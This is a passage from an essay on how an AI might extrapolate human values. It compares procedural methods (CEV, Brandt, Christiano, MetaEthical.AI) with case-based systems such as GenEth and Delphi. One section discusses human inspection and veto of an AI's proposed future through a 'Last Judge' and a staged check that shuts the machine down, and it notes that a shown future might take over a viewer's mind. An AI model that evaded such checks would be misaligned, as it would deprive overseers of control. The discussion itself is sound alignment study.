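People may also disagree about the method. A commenter on the Arbital article imagines a dispute over whose values the procedure should count and how much weight each should get. Alice wants equal weight for every living person, and Bob wants it for every creature that anyone could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, would include everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would include future generations. The commenter adds that if the aim is to avoid a fight, the obvious approach is to give each party enough influence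 that it has no reason to start one. Equal weights would take a lot of influence away from nearly every AI researcher, investor and regulator.

Arbital's case for counting only living humans rests partly on avoiding conflict, since the dead can't withdraw their political support. If the living would, on reflection, want to include the dead, the extrapolation will show that. This is a sensible reason for a political agreement, but it gives Dennis no reason to think he was wrong.

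### What a survey found

In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 Americans to test whether ordinary people agree about methods. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and the sample was not nationally representative. As expected, the respondents disagreed about particular moral questions. About 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief within ten years.

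Most of those who thought early abortion was not immoral said that strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious would not change their view. If they are right about themselves, knowing more would change fewer minds than defenders of extrapolation hope. But people may not be good at predicting how they would react to evidence they have never seen.

The respondents then considered seven ways for a society to settle moral disagreements: democracy, world-class experts, maximising happiness, maximising consent, asking friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts. They rated how far they agreed that each one leads to good social policy, in four scenarios:

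1. The question came with no further details.
2. Respondents imagined a "good future" in which everyone is much smarter than today's smartest people, better educated than today's professors, free of physical need, and intent on finding the best solution.
3. In the same good future, the method reached the opposite of the respondent's own moral beliefs.
4. In the same good future, the method reached the opposite of the respondent's view on abortion.

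Average agreement rose from the first scenario to the second, then fell in the third and again in the fourth. Even in the fourth, the average respondent leaned towards agreement with six of the seven methods, all except friends and family.

This is only mildly encouraging for methodists, as Hobbhahn and Landgrebe say themselves. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. The vast majority also expected these methods to move society somewhat closer to their own views, and those who expected this more strongly tended to approve of the methods more. The correlations were all below 0.5, so this expectation probably explains only part of the approval. None of the questions mentioned AI. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) report a follow-up that used wording designed to break the result. Support weakened when, for example, the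 people making the decisions held moral or political beliefs opposed to the respondent's.

There is a bigger gap between the survey and what a methodist needs. The respondents approved of six methods without choosing one, and a machine needs a rule for cases where democracy and the experts disagree. The good future also contains people who "intend to find the best possible solution", a phrase that a programmer can't use, so the respondents may have been agreeing to something that nobody knows how to build.

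### Brandt's test of desires

The American philosopher Richard Brandt tried to do without such phrases. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed replacing the ordinary meaning of "rational", as applied to desires, with a definition that a psychologist could in principle test. By this definition, a desire is rational if it survives a process he called cognitive psychotherapy.

The process tests one of a person's desires against the information available in her day, which includes accepted science, whatever public evidence supports, and logic. She repeatedly calls the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the appropriate time. Nobody may praise her, scold her, reward her or use evaluative language. If the desire fades, it was irrational. Brandt was relying on the psychology of conditioning, in which people acquire many attractions and aversions by association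 and can lose them. For example, someone who dreads all dogs because one bit her as a child might lose the dread by thinking often and clearly enough about how the dogs she meets behave.

Testing a single desire this way takes little effort, and this is the only one of the three procedures here that a person could attempt today. But Brandt doesn't say how many repetitions are enough, and a desire that survives fifty might fade at the fifty-first. It is also hard to tell in advance which desires would survive. A machine with a good model of the person could help by predicting the result without putting her through the procedure.

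Brandt called the process "value-free reflection", but it contains a value choice. He counts information as relevant if thinking about it would change how attractive something is to the person. This test is purely causal, so it has the same problem as the novel that turns altruists into egoists. A nurse who wants to keep working on a burns ward might lose that desire if she pictured the worst afternoons there in detail every evening for a month. She already knew what those afternoons were like, so it is hard to say what mistake this would correct. A cruel desire like Harriet's might survive any amount of information, and it would then pass the test. Brandt decided that a desire has authority if it survives this treatment, which is a value judgment that facts about conditioning could not settle.

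### Christiano's simulated person

Brandt's test works on a person's desires one at a time. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed letting a simulated person do all the thinking. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value, rather than the values themselves.

The input is a record of how one person responds to what she sees and hears. The simplest program that fits the record serves as a mathematical model of her. In the definition, this model inhabits a simulated environment with access to powerful computers, where it can think for centuries if necessary. Eventually it settles on a utility function, U, which gives every possible outcome a score. The AI's goal is to make that score as high as possible.

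Nobody could run this procedure. Finding the simplest program that fits a body of data is uncomputable in general, and even with an approximate model, simulating centuries of thought would take a great deal of computation. But the AI doesn't need to run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number is definite although nobody will ever count it, and mathematicians can estimate it closely without listing the primes. A capable AI might estimate U in a similar way, by reasoning about what such a person would probably conclude.

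This depends on the AI accurately predicting what an imaginary person would conclude after centuries in an imaginary room. An AI might become powerful while still poor at this unusual kind of reasoning. The person might also reach bad conclusions because her life there would be so unlike any real one.

The deliberation ends when she gives her answer, but somebody has to decide how long she may take. The blog essay lists other choices that whoever writes the definition must make, including whose brain to model, at what age, and in what surroundings. Each of these could affect U. Even simplifying the model involves moral choices. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, so perhaps the model should leave hunger out. But knowing hunger is part of what makes people care about the suffering of others, so perhaps the model should include it and let her make decisions only after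 she has eaten. The essay's author thinks best while walking or lying on a couch, and wonders whether the simulation should allow for that too.

### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku wanted more control over the reasoning than one gets by simulating a person and waiting. In 2019 Ku released MetaEthical.AI, which defines an ethical goal for an AI as a computer program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku's introduction to the project, assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level model of the world's causes and effects, including every adult human brain. The code is in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines it in English. The main steps are these:

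1. For each brain, the program looks for a decision algorithm that the brain carries out, with beliefs, preferences and choices. Let b be one step of the brain's activity, d one step of the algorithm, and f a translation from brain states into the algorithm's terms. The translation is acceptable only if f(b(s)) = d(f(s)) for every brain state s, so that running the brain and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.
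2. Many algorithms might pass that test. The program prefers one that compresses the brain's behaviour well, explains as much of it as possible, and makes the person's beliefs coherent and her choices sensible given her aims.
3. It works out what the person's thoughts refer to, starting with her sense experiences and building up from them by logic and causation.
4. It simulates all the ways in which the person might continue from her present state. Continuations count for more if they better satisfy her own standards for deciding what to value, if they are likely, and if she stays recognisably herself.
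5. It combines the values of these continuations into one utility function for the person, and then combines everyone's utility functions into one for the AI.

The program would finish once it had weighed every continuation, but no physical computer could get that far. Ku knows of only one uncomputable part, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, and would replace it with an approximation. The rest is computable but requires an amount of computation that Ku describes as "super-duper exponentially exponential". When Ku answered questions about the program, about 42% of its procedures had automated tests. These were mostly the easier procedures, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is awkward to test on a real one.

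The fourth step plays the same role as "more the people we wished we were" in CEV. A reader questioned it because it has to count some changes in a person's values as distortions, and one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher standards, whatever those are. This definition doesn't require Ku to know which standards people have, though Ku suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium. But it ranks those standards above everything else in the person, including wishes she may care about more.

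The last step also contains moral choices that can look like technical details. The first version used only the order in which people rank outcomes. Another reader pointed out that a ranking doesn't determine whether the AI should prefer a middling outcome or an even chance of the best and the worst, and Ku agreed to change it. The same reader noticed that merging two outcomes in the AI's model of the world shifts the compromise between people, so the choice of how to divide up the world affects whose wishes prevail.

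### How far the procedures are runnable

The three procedures do very differently on the four requirements for a runnable procedure.

| | Brandt's test | Christiano's definition | MetaEthical.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtainable inputs | Largely, for one willing person | Perhaps, if a record of behaviour is enough to model someone | No |
| Computable, affordable steps | Yes, for a few desires | No, but an AI might estimate the result | No, even with the uncomputable part replaced |
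| Stopping rule | Unclear | The simulated person gives her answer | Every continuation has been weighed |
| No undefined value word | Nearly ("ideally vivid", "appropriate time") | Yes, once its author fixes the set-up | Yes |

Brandt's test is the easiest to carry out but also the vaguest, while Ku's program is the most exact but would need far too much computation to run. Still, Ku and Christiano described how to get from facts about people to a value target without using "good", "wise" or "better" as an unexplained term, which critics of extrapolation often suggest is impossible. The engineer's complaint that nobody could even write such a program down is therefore too strong.

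The age of a simulated woman and a formula for weighing her possible futures replace the word "wiser". A machine can use both, but the problem remains that somebody has to choose the age and the formula.

### Chisholm's two objections

Chisholm had two objections to methodism, both aimed at Locke. He thought Locke's rule about sense experience was sweeping yet arbitrary, because the empiricist gives no reason to adopt it over another rule. He also thought that anyone who applied it strictly would have to give up much of what people plainly know, even about the ordinary physical things around them.

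The first objection applies directly to the exact procedures. If one programmer simulates a person for a hundred years and another for a thousand, it is hard to imagine how either could show that the other was wrong. According to the blog essay on Christiano's proposal, this replaces the question of what is right and wrong, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with one about which nobody has useful intuitions.

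A methodist could reply that the choice won't matter if every reasonable set-up leads to the same values, but that convergence would need its own evidence. A better reply is that the procedure is a kind of treaty, which people sign because they can live with the terms, not because it has been proved correct. If Alice, Bob and the others all accept a thousand years, the figure is arbitrary only in the way that driving on the left is. This reply seems to help methodists, but it works only if people would actually agree to the procedure, and the survey is weak evidence that they would agree to any particular one. Even if they did, their agreement wouldn't show that the resulting values are good.

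Chisholm's second objection is harder to answer. Arbital describes a case in which 90% of people turn out to be selfish at the core, so that any reasonable extrapolation of them endorses a world where they have rights but can create artificial people and hurt them. They also want this strongly enough to outweigh everyone who objects. A consistent methodist has to accept the result, because the procedure was supposed to decide the matter. Hardly anyone would accept it, because most people are surer that it is wrong to create people in order to hurt them than they are of any rule for extrapolating wishes.

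Christiano doesn't rely on the procedure alone either. He says his formalization doesn't adequately solve the problem of controlling AI. He claims only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that met a "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it would not obviously have terrible consequences. Applying that bar requires being able to recognize some consequences as terrible.

The methodist's best response is that the Greeks were just as sure that death in battle was glorious. If a confident judgment can always overrule the procedure, the procedure can't serve its purpose of correcting confident mistakes. So the methodist can't let all such judgments count, though it would be unreasonable to expect that none will. In practice, the dispute is about who may look at the result before the AI acts on it.

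### Whether anyone may inspect the result

If the Greeks had built CEV and looked at its plans before letting it run, Arbital suggests, they would have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in the future it proposed. They would have been tempted to override it, which would have defeated the purpose. But if they had refused to look, to avoid that temptation, they could have missed a mistake in the program that would turn their world into paperclips. Inspection lets people find bugs, but it also creates a moral hazard, because people who can correct the machine can also bend it to their own wishes.

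Even a conscientious person from as recently as 1800 would have admired much of the medicine of 2000, but might still have rejected that world as a whole on learning that women voted and that people of different races married. He would also have been horrified by nuclear weapons, with good reason. He couldn't have told from his horror alone which of these changes were mistakes.

Yudkowsky thinks that, as a rough rule in ordinary life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. He would apply different precautions to a powerful machine, because if CEV could never go beyond what people would readily accept, it could never have produced an answer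 the Greeks didn't want to hear.

The Last Judge is meant to keep the inspection while removing most of the temptation to adjust the outcome. In Arbital's version, the judge answers only yes or no, and after a no the programmers learn nothing else. To ensure this, Arbital suggests that the judge, a volunteer, might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The judge can't edit the future to suit herself or tell the programmers which changes she would like. Looking may still be dangerous, because a simulated future could contain things that would damage or take over the mind of anyone who saw them.

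A single bit is a small amount of influence only if the team doesn't keep trying. A judge who rejects 999 futures and accepts the thousandth has a lot of influence over the outcome. Repeated attempts are also dangerous because the judge can miss flaws. According to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen tries at defining CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose that one attempt in twenty is sound, and that a good judge passes every sound attempt and catches nine out of ten flawed ones. Out of 100 attempts, she would pass the 5 sound ones and about 9 or 10 of the 95 flawed ones, so roughly two-thirds of the futures she approved would be flawed.

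For the case of the selfish majority, Arbital proposes a more elaborate check in which no living person sees the output:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone on Earth. If any extrapolated person worries about the coming check, it removes the worry, so that nobody's wishes change in order to pass.
2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. This group may only vote yes or no on the first result. The machine also removes any thought of holding out for a better alternative, because the question is whether the result is too horrible to allow.
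3. If they vote yes, the machine acts on the first result. If they vote no, it extrapolates everyone again, leaving out whatever parts of people would ignore the welfare and wishes of others if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolation votes on this second result, and if it says no again, the machine shuts down safely.

The filter in the third step requires the builders to decide, before any extrapolation, that indifference to others is disqualifying. This is the kind of moral judgment that the procedure was supposed to make unnecessary. The decision is still easy to sympathise with, and anyone who thinks it is fine to act without regard for others is badly placed to complain when the builders leave that part of him out.

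The same is true of the votes. A veto adds nothing unless it can reject a future that the procedure has approved, and whoever casts it must think that future is bad regardless of the procedure's result. Methodists could answer that the contributors' vote is the output of a second procedure, since it comes from extrapolated people. They would be right, but the builders added that second procedure because they could already imagine the first producing results they would refuse to accept.

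Extrapolating the voters also has a practical drawback. If a bug in the extrapolation turns everyone's wishes into a wish for paperclips, it may do the same to the voters' wishes, and they will then approve the outcome. A living judge would notice the error, but she might also veto the end of glorious deaths in battle. A team could make such a veto less likely by telling her to stop only outcomes that almost anyone would recognise as catastrophic, such as everybody's death. But the team would then have to list the catastrophes before it had a procedure for deciding what belonged on the list.

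## The particularist view, which starts from judged cases

A particularist would tell that team to go ahead and write the list. People know that killing everybody would be a catastrophe, and they didn't learn it from a procedure. The team can use verdicts like this one to help choose a principle for cases nobody has judged yet.

### Chisholm's defence

Chisholm thought that a person can know she has a hand without applying any test. Once she knows enough things of this kind, she can work out criteria from them. For example, people sometimes suffer illusions, but their senses are usually right, so Chisholm adopts a rule he credits to St Augustine, which is to trust the senses unless the occasion gives grounds for suspicion, such as a memory of having been drugged. A first draft of such a rule will accept too many beliefs, and he would tighten it by checking it against more cases.

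The same knowledge can show that a procedure has gone wrong. Thomas Reid described a traveller who unsuspectingly follows a good road in the wrong direction. When it ends in a coal pit, he needs little judgment to see his mistake. Sider's student handout *Chisholm* uses the familiar "proof" that 2 = 1. It starts from x = y and proceeds by ordinary-looking steps, one of which divides both sides by x − y, which is zero. A student who can't find that step still knows that the proof contains an error. Particularists would likewise say that the procedure that extrapolates Arbital's selfish majority must contain a fault, even if nobody can find it.

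Judgments about cases may also be more trustworthy than principles. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) compares them to grammar, where most people can tell whether a sentence is correct but few can state the rules. The entry also says that people largely agree about which cases count as knowledge but don't agree at all about philosophical principles. The grammar comparison applies fairly well to ethics, but the point about agreement applies only partly. Nearly everyone condemns torture for fun, while the Americans in Hobbhahn and Landgrebe's survey were split over early abortion.

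DePaul cites two Oxford philosophers, H. A. Prichard and David Ross, whose views resemble Chisholm's. Prichard argued in 1912 that moral philosophy is mistaken when it tries to prove that we have the duties we already recognise. He thought that someone who doubts he must repay a debt should picture the situation clearly and judge it again, because no general argument will help him more. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross held that we first see in particular cases that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act, and learn the general principle from those cases. He called such considerations prima facie duties, meaning that each has some weight but others can outweigh it. Ross was certain of these duties but thought people had only probable opinions about what to do when they conflict, which is when a machine would most need guidance.

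A particularist judges a new case by generalising from old ones. One of DePaul's footnotes shows how a generalisation can fit every old case, with every verdict correct, and still misidentify what made the acts wrong. All killings of Jews at Auschwitz in 1944 were wrong, but not because of where or when they happened.

### Whether the starting judgments have any support

Critics object that the particularist's first judgments are an unsupported assumption. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she can't easily defend them, because further judgments about cases would need support too, and relying on anything else would mean giving up particularism. Chisholm argued that "we do know many things, after all", but this only restates the assumption. Robert Amico objected that it gives no independent reason to prefer particularism to its rivals.

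Chisholm replied that the problem has no solution, so he wasn't offering one. He preferred particularism because it lets people give a reasonable account of knowledge, whereas he thought methodists and sceptics could make no progress. He also left open the possibility that someone would find a better kind of methodism. This modest reply is convincing for beliefs about our own hands and memories, where hardly anyone disputes the initial judgments. It is less convincing in ethics, because the Greeks could have given a reasonable account of virtue that fitted all their judgments about glorious death.

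Sankey's *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium* gives the starting set more support by combining Chisholm's view with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is warranted if a reliable process produced it. A person's first judgments can then be warranted even if she can't prove that they are. But philosophers dispute how far to trust moral intuitions, partly because there is no agreed test for a conscience like the ones opticians use for eyesight.

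Paul Moser's 1989 version deals better with the Greeks. He begins with "considered, but revisable, judgments" about particular cases, draws principles from them, and keeps revising both until they explain each other as well as possible. A Greek who began by admiring death in battle could later revise that judgment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this answers the sceptic, since a revisable assumption is still an assumption. For someone building an AI, the bigger difficulty is that the machine needs a rule for when a judgment should give way to a principle, and the judgments don't contain one.

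### GenEth

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program that generalises from cases much as Ross described. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how the program derives a principle from cases that ethicists have already decided.

One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The ethicist scores both options, taking control and leaving the driver alone, on how far each satisfies or violates a set of duties. The first two cases involve three duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, and respecting the driver's autonomy. The program handles them as follows:

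1. In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving him alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave him alone, so the program subtracts the first set of scores from the second and stores (0, 0, 2) as a preference to accept. It stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as one to reject.
2. The program starts with a principle that accepts everything and raises its thresholds until it rejects the reversed case. The result is to prefer an action if it is at most 1 point worse on autonomy.
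3. In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist prefers to take control, which gives (0, 2, −2). The existing principle gets this wrong, because taking control is 2 points worse on autonomy.
4. The program searches again and finds a principle with two clauses. It prefers an action that is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, or one that is at most 1 point worse on both lane and autonomy.

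This principle gets both cases right. By the time it covers six cases and two more duties, it has five clauses. Under one of them, the car should take over from a speeding driver unless that would put someone in greater danger, as it might if the driver were rushing a passenger to hospital.

GenEth also detects contradictions, where two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. If the ethicist stands by both verdicts, she has to add a duty or use a finer scale to tell the cases apart. This changes the description of the cases but keeps the verdicts, as a particularist would want.

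To test the program, the Andersons put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, whose answers matched GenEth's 123 times out of 140, or about 88%. The test was rather easy, because about 60% of the questions came from the training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed with GenEth on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should keep trying to change a patient's mind about treatment. The Andersons think machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

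Six cases also leave gaps, as the Andersons acknowledge. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, and the car could take over and hold the lane. One clause supports taking control because the car would stay in its lane, and another supports leaving her in control because that prevents harm. The principle therefore ranks each action above the other. To fix this, someone has to think of another case and add it.

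### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on the verdicts of many ordinary people instead of a few ethicists. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how Delphi's developers gathered 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations from existing datasets. Crowdworkers had made these judgments, and the developers left them unchanged in a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank. They then used the Norm Bank to further train an 11-billion-parameter language model that had already been trained on common-sense questions. Given a short description of an act, Delphi returned a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a comment such as "it's rude".

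In a later account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments about cases. Jiang and colleagues took this approach because machines were bad at applying abstract rules to complicated situations, and because learning from many people left less room for the researchers' own values.

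Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of examples it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. It could also adjust its labels to context, labeling killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

Members of the public soon found stranger answers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi thought it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but called $15 billion wasteful. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's developers admitted that it struggled with illegal acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, also found that it almost always agreed with "Sometimes I am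 proud of my country", apparently because it took "sometimes" to be included in "always", whereas most people would take it to mean "sometimes but not always".

Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi standard questionnaires to find out what moral principles it had learned. Its answers ranked care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, as younger and more liberal Americans tend to do. The crowdworkers who labelled its training cases were probably younger and more liberal than the country overall. Its answers also agreed with every statement about giving everyone's welfare equal weight and with none about harming some people for the greater good. Generalising from cases had given Delphi something like a moral outlook, largely that of the crowdworkers.

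Jiang and colleagues tested for prejudice by pairing 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi denied 1.3% of the resulting statements, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the researchers wrote that a group "should have" a right instead of "has" it, the figure fell to 0.2%. The "has" wording can be read as a claim about how the world treats people, so some of the denials may have been accurate reports of injustice. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) had already objected to this blurring of description and morality, arguing that a machine that issues moral judgments reinforces norms even if its makers call it descriptive.

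Delphi's developers now accept that it needs general principles as well as cases, because a system trained only on people's verdicts also learns their shared prejudices. They built a second version that combines Delphi's answers with ten general moral rules and chooses the verdict that violates the fewest constraints. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally charged questions meant to trip it up, but fell by 2% on the Norm Bank. They say Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions.

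### Learning from judged cases since Delphi

Large language models now predict many moral judgments without a specially collected set of examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the larger models closely match people's average preferences in the Moral Machine study, which asked whom a self-driving car should spare. But the models tend to give almost the same answer every time on questions that divide people, and their judgments vary with the language in which the question is asked.

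What language models learn from examples is less clear. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) found that extra training on moral examples raised scores, but attributed the gains to the models learning which words tend to occur together. This is a modern form of DePaul's worry about accidental properties. *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by training a model to identify the values at stake, such as care or fairness, and explain how an act's consequences affect them before it judges the act. The first study tested Mistral models weaker than today's best, so its result may not hold for newer systems.

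Inverse Constitutional AI is closer to GenEth, because it derives written principles from judged cases. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) describes a method in which a language model reads pairs of replies and suggests principles that would explain why somebody preferred one reply to the other. The method then groups similar principles, picks one from each group, tests these against all the pairs, and keeps those that pass.

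Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that a list of principles isn't yet a decision rule, because it doesn't determine what to do when the principles conflict. They applied the same lists by giving them to a language model and by taking a majority vote among the principles, and the two methods agreed only 73% of the time. The language model recovered people's preferences in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewriting weak principles using counterexamples raised agreement between the methods to 78%. GenEth avoids this ambiguity by using numerical thresholds as its clauses, but this works only because an ethicist has scored every case by hand.

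Other researchers use the cases directly. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) proposes finding past cases that resemble a new one, choosing the precedents that apply, and using them to decide the new case, as a court might. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a related project, which is appealing because people may agree about particular cases when they can't agree on principles. Reasoning from precedent is probably the most practical form of particularism for AI. It still needs a way to decide which precedents apply, because two cases can be alike in one respect and different in another.

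### Why choices alone don't reveal what someone wants

These systems mostly treat the verdicts they learn from as correct. Value extrapolation can't do that, because it has to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observed behaviour is enough on its own to do this.

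They describe a person in two parts. Her reward function, R, represents what she wants by scoring each action in each situation. Her planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her reasoning and biases. Together they produce her policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. Suppose a machine has her exact policy and only has to work out R. Every possible reward function is compatible with π, because one can always choose a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

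Such a planner looks like a cheat, and the usual remedy would be to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and show that this doesn't help. Suppose Fred makes three choices:

| Fred's options | What he does | Scores if he wants to help people | Scores if he wants to harm people |
|---|---|---|---|
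| Return a lost wallet or keep it | Returns it | Return 1, keep 0 | Return −1, keep 0 |
| Warn a skater about thin ice or say nothing | Warns her | Warn 1, say nothing 0 | Warn −1, say nothing 0 |
| Visit a sick friend or stay at home | Visits | Visit 1, stay 0 | Visit −1, stay 0 |

A perfectly rational Fred who wants to help people always takes the option that scores higher by his own goal. He would make the same choices if he wanted to harm people but were perfectly irrational, always taking the option that scores lower by that goal. Watching him for longer won't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same future choices. In general, let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so it is almost as simple. An AI that accepted it would think Fred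 kept failing to harm people, and might help him by letting the skater drown.

Some explanations are simpler than either of these but no more useful. One is that Fred wants nothing and just behaves as he does. Another is that he wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account has to be longer because it must include his biases and how strong each one is. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Their results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the true explanation was a single character long.

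The theorem about behaviour also applies to moral verdicts, because giving a verdict is behaviour. A crowdworker who marks an act "wrong" may be stating a conviction, guessing what others think, or clicking quickly to finish the job. To learn from the mark, a machine needs an assumption about how verdicts relate to values, which it can't get from more verdicts. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "normative assumption", meaning an assumption about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational.

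Pure particularism, which starts from cases and nothing else, can't be implemented as a way of extrapolating values. An instruction to find the most sensible interpretation of the cases leaves the value word "sensible" undefined, and defining it means adopting a criterion before using the cases. GenEth and Delphi did run, but their makers had already decided to treat the verdicts as correct, or at least as what the machine should reproduce. That decision is enough for imitating people's judgments, but not for identifying which of them are mistaken. A human particularist doesn't notice that a criterion is missing because she interprets other people all the time without instructions.

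### Letting people supply the interpretation

An obvious reply is that the machine could learn this skill from people. Nearly everyone would call Fred kind rather than an incompetent villain. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when others are being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. A particularist can add judgments like "Fred was angry and didn't mean it" to a starting set that includes "killing Steve would be wrong". Current language models have learned a great many such judgments from text and would easily interpret Fred as kind.

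This reply is good enough for most everyday cases. It doesn't save pure particularism, because what people say about Fred is more behaviour to interpret, and the machine has to assume that they mean it and are usually right. But that assumption is much like Augustine's rule about the senses, and it is far easier to accept than a formula for weighing someone's possible futures.

Harder cases need more than this. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand and stays in, though Bob is betting as if his is even better. She may want his money and have worked out that he is probably bluffing, or she may believe his confidence and want to win his affection by letting him take her money. Her friends might disagree about which it is. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's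 manner, provided the labels in the code meant what they seemed to mean, but the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

People's interpretations also depend on who is asked and how. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also affect what people say about their own values. If Fred calls his anger at Steve a lapse on Monday and perfectly justified on Friday, the machine has two conflicting judgments about the same case and can't determine from them which one to keep.

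## The coherentist view, which adjusts principles and judgments together

A coherentist would look at what else Fred believes. Suppose he thinks anger is justified only when someone has done wrong, and admits that Steve hasn't. Friday's verdict then clashes with the rest of his views, which gives the machine a reason to keep Monday's. But if Fred still defended his anger after a good night's sleep and a talk with Steve, his general belief about anger might have to change instead.

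### From rules of inference to principles of justice

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described this way of thinking in 1954, when he was trying to explain what justifies a rule of inference. In a passage quoted in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024), he said that we amend a rule if it yields an inference we won't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't amend. For example, the rule that whatever has always happened will keep happening implies that a man of ninety who has woken up every morning so far will never die. Nearly everyone would rather amend the rule than accept that conclusion. In other cases we reject the inference. We wouldn't accept a wet street as proof of rain just because rain makes streets wet, since a burst pipe could also have wet the street, and the inference breaks a rule of logic we wouldn't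 give up. Goodman admitted that this justification is circular, but called the circle virtuous.

John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His 1951 proposal, which inspired Delphi, started only from judgments about particular cases, so DePaul counts it as a form of particularism. By the 1970s Rawls was including judgments at every level of generality, from verdicts on single acts to first principles.

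Rawls wanted to start only from considered judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person making them should be reasonably well informed, neither frightened nor upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls also left out judgments in which she has little confidence. These filters can exclude judgments worth keeping. Someone might notice an injustice only because it upsets her. The encyclopedia also describes a person with far-right commitments who feels some faint attraction to equality and liberty. Filtering by confidence would remove the judgments most likely to reform him.

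In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit her initial judgments and revises the few judgments that don't fit. Rawls preferred the wide version, in which she also considers rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may change her mind completely. He treated even his firmest convictions, such as the injustice of religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points".

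Norman Daniels spelled out the wide version in 1979. He added background theories to the judgments and principles, covering subjects such as human psychology, what a person is, and what morality is for. These theories help identify principles that fit the known cases only by accident. In DePaul's Auschwitz example, any sensible theory of why killing is wrong would imply that the place and date are irrelevant.

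Background theories can help justify a principle only if they have some support of their own. Suppose a woman judges that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle to match. She then defends the principle with two theories. The first is that people should be badly off only through choices they are responsible for, and the second is that nobody is responsible for any choice. If her only reason for believing the second theory is her original judgment, she has just used that judgment twice. Daniels therefore required background theories to rest partly on different judgments from those that support the principles.

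### One conflict worked by hand

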